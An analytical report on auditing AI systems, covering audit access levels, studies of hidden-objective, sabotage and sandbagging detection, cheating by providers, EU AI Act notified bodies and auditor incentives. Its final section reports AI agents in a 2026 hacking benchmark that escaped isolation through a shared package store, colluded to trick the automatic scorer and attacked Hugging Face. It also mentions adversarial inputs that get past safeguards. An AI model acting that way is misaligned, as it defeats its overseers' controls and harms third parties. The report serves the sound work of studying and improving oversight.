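The current debate began with that paper, in which Casper and colleagues argued that outside audits of the leading models, which in early 2024 relied mainly on outputs, had too little access. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the model's behaviour, and software can use those calculations to search for inputs that make the model fail. Such searches find apparent gibberish that gets past a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think of typing. An auditor who can retrain the model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, since retraining on a few harmful examples can undo most of that training.

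The paper's most ambitious claim is that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. If the auditor could use white-box access to show that the model's activations contain no information about the user's politics, the model could not be adapting its answers to them. But a capable model will probably represent the user's politics simply because the user mentioned them, so auditors will seldom get this result. The paper describes these methods as imperfect.

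While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it carries less risk than deeper access and works for any type of model. It also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the company gives the auditor the same system as its customers. The two papers are compatible, because the minimum can still be too little for some audits, but neither measured which audits need more.

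### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho published such measurements in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They point out that an auditor also needs data, meaning enough queries to the model, and computing power to analyse the answers. They varied access, data and computing power on three audit tasks.

In each task, the auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained to do the audit with the information it was given. The researchers measured the auditor's computing power by the probe's size. They increased its access in steps, first to the model's output, then to the raw scores or word probabilities behind the output, and then to the model's hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination of probe size and access level 64 times.

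The first task was to estimate how unequally a model treats two groups. A model that gives a positive result to 60% of men and 50% of women has a gap of 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the probe estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups, which can be estimated from outputs alone.

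In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and made the substitutions hard to spot by taking each one from the most similar input that had received the opposite result with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by how often it rated a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

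A probe that saw only the yes-or-no result scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. Access still mattered most, since more queries helped little beyond about 100 per model and a larger probe rarely helped.

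In the third task, the probe had to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google's Gemma series, Meta's Llama series and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and the probe could not see the instruction. It was trained on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts. On the same scale, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

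The results differed between models in ways the averages don't show. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving the score, and more data could make up for missing layers. A rule about access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

The lie detector also did not generalise well. With the most data and access, it averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows a dangerous fact. It did no better than guessing on one kind, and more data or access sometimes made it worse. It may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor looking for lies that a model was not instructed to tell should not expect a score close to 0.98.

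Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits and that a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The small classifiers are the weakest part of the evidence. Each took five numbers as input, learned from synthetic data and had fewer than 1,000 parameters. The largest probes in the fairness task were more than 200 times the size of the model they audited, an advantage no auditor of a large language model will have. The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to a real hiring tool, but the reason for the fairness result should, because a gap between groups is a property of a system's outputs, whatever its size.

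Regulators should therefore be wary of prescribing one level of access for every audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. It proposes three levels of access: black-box, with minimal information; grey-box, with substantial information; and white-box, with comprehensive information. These levels would give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, but someone would still have to decide which level a particular question needs.

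### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked teams of researchers to identify it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but differences in skill between the teams could also explain it.

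Software can repeat the game many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea, and when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent found signs in the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated its results.

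A larger experiment from February 2026 points the other way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%.

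The two results conflict less than they appear to. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's game. The best black-box tools also needed more access than a customer's chat window provides, because they had to bypass the chat format. And the investigator often failed to use good evidence that was available, either because it ignored a tool or because it could not separate the signal from the noise. An auditor who can access activations but can't interpret them may do worse than one who asks better questions.

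Reading a model's outputs carefully can be enough to detect overt misbehavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman et al. (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher two hours to examine automated tests of five models, three of which their colleagues had trained to sabotage the company's work. He correctly classified all five by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts.

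Models that hide their capabilities are harder to catch, even with deep access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which auditors who could read activations judged one model in five correctly, and only two in five once they could also retrain the models.

### When a company answers the auditor differently

A company usually knows that an audit is under way. If it recognises the auditor's account or questions, it can give the auditor better answers than its customers get and leave the product unchanged. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives an example from online advertising. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches repeatedly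 and deleted the ads they turned up, so the regulators saw far fewer scam ads without Meta having to verify its advertisers systematically.

A company can cheat in a fairness audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and the gap in approval rates is 0.01 above the permitted limit. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the lender has to falsify only two answers to pass.

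The auditor can include "canaries", applications whose true result it already knows, for instance because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company falsifies m of n answers and has a probability q of failing to recognise each of k canaries, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With two false answers in 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, that chance is about 2%.

Godinot and colleagues propose to hide from the company which answers the auditor will use. Their "oblivious" audit has four steps:

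1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that the auditor would detect any later change.
3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

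In the third step, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position of the answer it wants and zeros everywhere else. The company's computer combines the list with the stored answers without decrypting the list, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. The auditor gets the answer it wanted and learns nothing about the others, without revealing to the company which one it chose.

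The company now has to falsify answers throughout the long list. It also has to falsify more of them than hiding the gap in the full list would take, because a random sample can show a larger gap. In a test on credit-card data, hiding half of the gap between men and women took 38 false answers in an ordinary audit and 152 in an oblivious one. Because the oblivious list was twice as long, the share of false answers only doubled, from 0.56% to 1.1%. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the company rose from 20% to 36%. It rose from 68% to 90% in a dataset on reoffending with a large racial gap, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in a dataset with a tiny gap, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

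"Manipulation-proof" is therefore too strong a name. The proof calculates how many false answers would be enough to pass with a chosen probability, and a company willing to take a bigger risk could try fewer false answers. The company also knows the long list, so it can improve its answers to everything on it while treating other customers as before. The method works only if the list represents real use, the regulator can compel the company to take part, and the auditor has canaries that look like any other case. Canaries are easy to get for a public website but harder to get for a hiring tool sold only to employers.

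The cryptography is fast enough to be practical. Retrieving an answer from a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no results, took about a thousandth of a second. The main extra computation is running the model on the longer list. But Godinot and colleagues analysed yes-or-no decisions, and a chatbot's free-form answers would be much harder to cover, because no agreed list of questions could represent everything people ask.

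### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A rival who obtained the weights would have the model without the expense of training it, and a criminal could run it without the company's safeguards. Training data may contain personal information, and privacy law restricts who can see it. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people used it to reconstruct features of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation.

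A notified body can demand a model's parameters only as a last resort, under point 4.5 of Annex VII, although the Commission can demand source code for a general-purpose model under Article 92. The last-resort rule works for checking error rates, which the body can measure from the model's outputs. It works less well if a company has falsified its answers, because the body will see nothing wrong and have no reason to ask for more access.

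An auditor can inspect a model's weights without having a copy of them. Casper and colleagues suggest a remote connection that lets auditors run almost any test while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some combinations of activations and weights would allow an auditor to reconstruct the model, so the company needs a way to object to a request, and somebody has to settle the dispute. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

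Confidentiality agreements can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. That is plausible for leaks of know-how, but giving more people access to the weights also gives thieves more people to target.

Remote access through the company's own servers also makes it easier for the company to record the tests and prepare for them, which the Code of Practice forbids without the evaluator's permission. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend test environments that keep the company's secrets from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this with secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

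The trade-secret objection is a strong argument against giving auditors copies of the weights. It is much weaker against supervised inspection, and weaker still against letting auditors run more queries, which may be all a fairness audit needs.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by access, time and methods. Their estimates of cost are very uncertain.

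| Level | Typical access and duration | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, word probabilities, some internal documents; weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out, differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, test logs, samples of training data, staff interviews; months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
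| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and decisions; several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams; continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would also check that the model it examined was the one in use, which guards against a company simply handing over a different model.

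Many of the people who wrote the scale work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they stand to gain from demand for deeper audits. But they are frank about how little AAL-1, the best practice as of January 2026, can detect. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets.

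Auditors sometimes get less access than even AAL-1 calls for. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, as Goyal and colleagues recount. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Embedded evaluators may bring audits closer to AAL-2, but only if they can repeat the company's tests, interview staff in different departments and examine the models that customers actually use.

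## The shortage of qualified auditors

Better access helps only auditors who have the skills to use it. AI companies also want to hire people who can judge whether a face-recognition test was fair or whether a language model is hiding an ability. The EU AI Act depends on such people at the notified bodies that certify high-risk systems, at the outside evaluators that developers of large models hire, and at the Commission's AI Office.

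### How an organisation becomes a notified body

A testing company cannot appoint itself. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from the German regulator, explains that notification is the official message in which a member state tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated an assessor. Articles 28 to 35 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, set out the steps:

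1. The member state sets up a notifying authority, which may leave the checking of candidates to the national accreditation body. The officials who decide on a candidate must not be the ones who assessed it.
2. The company applies in the country where it is established. It lists the procedures and the types of AI system for which it claims to be competent, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one.
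3. The authority checks the company against Article 31.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it relies on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission decides.
5. The Commission gives the body an identification number and adds it to a public list.

Besides independence and liability insurance, Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. The body can subcontract tasks if the provider agrees, but its own staff must be able to judge the subcontractor's work. A company therefore has to pay for a fairly broad team before it can accept its first customer.

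Jacobs and colleagues say accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence. For the procedure in Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. For some radio equipment and recreational boats, it recommends a standard for auditors of management systems, but says the auditors must also know the product. Both standards predate the Act and cover assessors of every kind, so they don't specify how much machine learning an examiner should know, and someone has to work that out separately.

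The European Commission's NANDO database holds the official count of notified bodies. According to the Commission's *Notified bodies* page, it also lists each body's number and the tasks it may perform. Company announcements are a poor substitute. For example, the headline of BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* calls the testing company DEKRA the first to certify high-risk biometric technology, but the text reports only that DEKRA was the first to be accredited for this work. An accredited company has good evidence for step 3, but it cannot issue a certificate under the Act until a member state has notified it and the period for objections has passed.

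Even a testing company with many experts cannot apply until its country has named an authority to apply to, and many countries were slow to do so. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed delays in designating both authorities and assessors among the problems the Omnibus was meant to address.

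The AI Act also sets no target for the number of notified bodies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, sets a soft one. Its Article 35 tells member states to "strive to ensure" a sufficient number by 11 December 2026 (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Notification*, 2024). That law may also worsen the shortage of AI auditors, because some of the same testing companies will need software specialists for both laws.

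Losing a notified body would be serious in a market with few of them. If an authority withdraws a body's designation, the certificates that the body properly issued can stay valid for nine months, but only if the provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. A provider whose notified body was the only one competent in its technology might find no replacement and lose its certificate through no fault of its own. An authority that knows this may hesitate to withdraw a weak body's designation.

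### The warning from medical-device assessors

Most of the early warnings came from medicine, where notified bodies already examine software that helps doctors diagnose patients. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, told the Commission in October 2025 that it feared a shortage of assessors. Team-NB said this would jeopardise enforcement, "massively hinder" the application of the Act and delay new products.

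Team-NB gave two main reasons. If the rules are unclear or keep changing, developers will submit incomplete applications, which take extra rounds of review. Highly detailed rules on staff qualifications would also force bodies to employ more specialists, raising their costs. It proposed that authorities rely on the existing frameworks for designating its members, and that officials consider reimbursing bodies for their rising costs.

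Team-NB's members would benefit from both proposals, since a shortcut for existing bodies favours them over newcomers. Their objection to detailed qualifications also deserves some suspicion, because an association of examiners has an interest in lower requirements for examiners. But they have already experienced one shortage, under the 2017 medical-device regulation.

That regulation replaced older, looser rules and required every notified body to obtain a new designation. It entered into force in May 2017, but the first body was not designated until January 2019. In January 2023, when the Commission proposed postponing the deadlines, there were 36 designated bodies. According to the proposal, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The bodies expected to reach only about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, when the last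 certificates under the old rules would expire.

The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadlines. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices got until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028, if they applied for a new certificate in time. Hospitals could therefore keep buying devices they relied on, but thousands of products stayed on sale for years without being examined under the stricter rules.

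The medical device precedent is an imperfect guide, partly because designating notified bodies for medical devices is unusually demanding. According to the European Commission's *Notified bodies* page for medical devices, national authorities verify each candidate with the help of other European experts, whereas an accredited applicant under the AI Act faces a two-week objection period after its national check. Legislators may also feel less pressure to extend a deadline for stadium cameras than for heart valves. The precedent does apply directly to medical AI, because the same notified bodies have to take on AI Act work while they finish their existing medical device work.

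### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus adopted much of what Team-NB wanted. A company seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and undergo a single assessment, as can a body already designated under the product law. A body designated under several product laws, such as those for toys and lifts, needs to apply only once for an AI designation that covers all of them. However, the single application is available only where the product law provides for one, so some of the benefit depends on changes to other legislation.

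The Omnibus also lets existing bodies start before they have an AI designation. According to the preamble, they can assess AI in the products they already cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. Article 43(3) requires them to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in these products apply only from 2 August 2028, so on that reading the temporary power expires about six months before any manufacturer needs it. Companies that want an early assessment can still use it, but a body that applies on the last day will have only about six months to get its designation before the rules apply.

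The conditions for using the temporary power are also odd. The body's existing notification must show that someone has already checked the body against four paragraphs of Article 31, on independence and competence. One of those paragraphs requires staff who know the AI Act's own requirements. An authority that last examined a body in 2019 cannot have checked for this knowledge, because the Act did not yet exist. Authorities will have to examine such bodies again or interpret the condition loosely.

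The new Annex XIV is more promising. It lists 22 codes that a body uses to state what it can assess: eleven for the product laws, three for biometrics and eight for technologies. A body that wants to examine the stadium's face-recognition software would probably claim the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. An authority that takes the codes seriously will ask who on the body's staff understands each technology, and refuse a code if nobody does.

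Text, images, sound and structured data each have their own technology code, though generative AI has only one, for systems that work in a single medium, such as text. A medical assistant that reads a scan and then writes a report would apparently fall under the catch-all code for "other emerging AI technologies", which also covers AI agents. A body could earn that code through experience with one kind of system and use it to examine a very different kind.

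The Omnibus therefore mainly speeds up designation. This helps competent bodies that are waiting for paperwork, and Team-NB can fairly point out that its members already certify AI products. But a single application form does not increase the number of auditors who can find bias in training data. Whether the reform adds expertise depends on how strictly authorities apply Article 31 and the codes, and those that started late will be under pressure to approve bodies quickly.

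### How large the shortage might be

The time needed to clear a queue, in years, is the number of systems multiplied by the expert days each one takes, divided by the expert days available per year. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume that each assessment takes 40 expert days and that each specialist has 100 days a year for new assessments, after training, administration and audits of existing customers.

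| Illustrative case | Systems | Expert days needed | Specialists | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | 300 | 12,000 | 60 | 2 years |
| Small market | 50 | 2,000 | 60 | 4 months |
| AI agents within the small market | 10 | 400 | 2 | 2 years |

The market for third-party audits will probably be small, since few systems need a notified body and biometrics vendors can avoid one by fully applying the standards. It may also stay small, because the Commission must consider notified bodies' capacity before it extends outside assessment to uses such as hiring. The later dates in the Omnibus give notified bodies time to recruit, so a severe general shortage of auditors is unlikely.

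But the last row of the table shows that even a small market can have a serious bottleneck. If ten of the 50 systems are AI agents and only two of the 60 specialists understand agents, the vendors of those ten systems wait as long as everyone does in the large market. Notified bodies would then be tempted to give the work to specialists in other areas. Medical AI is another likely bottleneck, because diagnostic software must usually go through a notified body and few examiners from other fields have the clinical knowledge.

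If all 50 vendors applied two months before the deadline, the 60 specialists would have 1,000 days between them, enough to finish only 25 systems. Authorities could reduce the rush by designating bodies early, so that vendors can apply sooner.

### The AI Office and the evaluators of large models

A shortage of notified bodies delays products, because a vendor that needs a certificate cannot sell without one. For general-purpose models, a shortage of evaluators can instead let more companies lawfully go without an evaluator, because the Code of Practice exempts a company that cannot find a qualified one.

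The pool of qualified auditors seems small, since the AI Office's July workshop on evaluators drew experts from only 19 organisations. An evaluator of biological risks has to understand both laboratory work and language models, and anyone who does can also work for an AI company. When a specialist leaves an evaluation organisation for a developer, the organisation has one fewer tester and may later have to examine that person's work.

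The AI Office recruits from the same pool. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report from September that about 40 people worked in the office's AI safety unit. The two figures probably describe the same unit, and the difference could be rounding or a few new recruits.

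*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In its 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission had estimated that the office's new tasks would take 53 full-time posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38. If these are the same posts, the Commission planned them for supervising AI systems and for running a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new AI under supervision. It would then be wrong to add the 38 to the 36 and conclude that the office had doubled its capacity to test models.

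If the Code's safety chapter applies to five to 15 companies, as its drafters assumed, 36 people amount to roughly two to seven officials per company. That is enough to read documents and ask good questions, but it is a small staff for testing several new models a year for all the risks in the Code. The Commission can appoint outside experts for its own evaluations, but the companies will often want to hire the same people as evaluators.

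In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. The report predicts that a team of 36 will mostly act on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, as Uuk recounts. The preamble to the Omnibus says that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, including permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

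Hiring more auditors would not solve the problem on its own, because even a large team can find little without good access. The AI Office can demand access by law, so a few people who know how to use that access may be more useful to it than a large department that can only process paperwork.

### Training auditors, or automating them

Financial auditors have qualifications, professional bodies and a code of conduct they can lose their licence for breaking. AI auditing has only the beginnings of these. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including rules on impartiality, for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. An auditor trained under ISO/IEC 42006 will have learned useful habits, such as tracing a decision through a company's records, but not how to test whether a model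 is safe.

The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It plans to bring together organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI auditors need. Starting with individual auditors makes sense, since there are no agreed test methods for accrediting whole companies. A shared description of the skills would also help EU authorities apply Article 31, even though the United Kingdom is outside the EU. A voluntary code has less effect than a binding one on auditors who break it, because customers can still hire them.

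AI could take over part of the work. AI agents already read transcripts and search for hidden behaviour much faster than people do. But Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that an AI auditor may share the weaknesses of the model it examines. Suppose a model misses 20% of the faults in its own work and an AI auditor also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%.

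Adding more copies of the auditor has limited benefit because their judgements are correlated. If the correlation between any two auditors is ρ, then n auditors are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Using models from different developers is therefore not enough to make their judgements independent.

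Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimates of how many faults an audit would catch come from a mathematical model with assumed values, so they are more useful for understanding how the problem works than for judging its size. The practical advice is sound, though. An auditor can use AI to go through millions of records, then have a person repeat the checks on which the conclusion depends. This makes each expert more productive, but the audit still needs an expert good enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

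## Who pays the auditor and controls the findings

Even a skilled auditor can have reasons to be lenient with a provider, because providers choose and pay their own notified bodies, which compete for business across the EU. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement in particular.

Suppose two notified bodies are competent to examine the stadium's face-recognition software. One tests the system itself on 30,000 faces, while the other accepts the vendor's measurements if they look convincing. Annex VII allows both approaches. The second body can charge less and finish sooner, so a vendor has reason to prefer it even if the software is good. The fans whom guards might wrongly stop have no say in the choice. Standards can fall without bribery because the stricter body loses customers.

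Concern for reputation does restrain auditors, because a certificate is worth buying only if people trust the body that issued it. A large testing company works in many industries and would lose a lot in a scandal. But this restraint works only if somebody discovers the bad certificate, which can take years, as it did with the French breast implants that a notified body had certified.

### The Act's safeguards

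Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that could conflict with their judgement. A body therefore cannot take money to repair a provider's software and then certify its own repairs. But it can still charge the provider for the assessment and for certifying the provider's other products. A testing company that earns far more from certifying a manufacturer's medical scanners than from assessing its AI has a reason to keep that manufacturer happy.

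The EU's general template for product laws, Decision 768/2008/EC, also says that assessors' pay must not depend on the number or results of their assessments. Article 31 does not repeat this rule. A body's duty to protect its impartiality arguably rules out a bonus for each certificate, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

A vendor may not apply to several notified bodies at once, but it can ask around beforehand to find one that is quick and undemanding. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, but a vendor that expects a refusal could withdraw its application first and apply to another body. EU medical-device law closes this gap by requiring notified bodies to report withdrawn applications too.

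Under Article 37, the Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence or its compliance with Article 31. It can ask the member state to act, and if the member state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation. This is a strong sanction, but the Commission may not have a reason to investigate, because a lenient body's customers are unlikely to complain and its files are confidential.

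Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards for audits of AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to choose an auditor for its leniency. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects the accountants of listed companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, but the company would still pay its auditor, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

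### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to carry out a yearly environmental audit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

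The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random to come under a new system, and the rest continued as before. The new system had these parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, so an auditor could not win work by being lenient.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
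- **Back-checks.** Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were making up passing numbers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

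The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest change relative to how widely pollution varies between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

The experiment is strong evidence about the reform as a whole because the plants were divided at random, so pre-existing differences between the two groups cannot easily explain the results. It is weaker evidence about any single part, because it changed how auditors were assigned and paid and added back-checks all at once. The results therefore don't show whether central payment alone would have made auditors honest.

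### What would carry over to AI

In both cases, an auditor who depends on the audited company for future work has a reason to please it. Notified bodies are probably more professional than Gujarat's auditors were, because they face accreditation and official monitoring, so fraud on the same scale is unlikely in Europe. A notified body is more likely to accept weak tests that it could have questioned.

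Back-checks would work well for some claims about AI systems. If a notified body reports one false alarm per 10,000 faces, a second examiner can run the same version of the software on a new set of faces from the same population. The vendor would have to preserve that version, because an update could change the result. The second examiner could also tell whether the original test set was unusually easy.

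They would work less well for judgements. Two competent people with good instruments should roughly agree on how much dust a smokestack emits, but two competent examiners could honestly disagree about whether a company's risk management is adequate, or whether a language model would sabotage its user's work. If their pay depended on agreement, each would learn to write what the other was likely to write. For these questions, a reviewer should check the auditor's reasoning and evidence instead of rewarding matching conclusions.

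Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. If only a few auditors understand a system, drawing from the whole pool makes little sense, but a regulator could still choose at random among those few or rotate them.

The EU already has part of the Gujarat model. The Commission chooses the notified body for the few systems that the AI Office must assess, although the provider still pays that body. The EU could extend this arrangement to all biometric systems, collect the fees in a common fund and repeat a random sample of the tests. Biometrics would be a good place to start because many of the important claims are error rates.

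Gujarat's reform also needed a regulator that could require plants to accept an assigned auditor. Developers of general-purpose models choose their own evaluators. Some of the best evaluators refuse payment, but their situation shows how a company can influence an auditor it doesn't pay.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an AI agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The testers ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and left one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

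Many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, as are an estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym. They worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". Most of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

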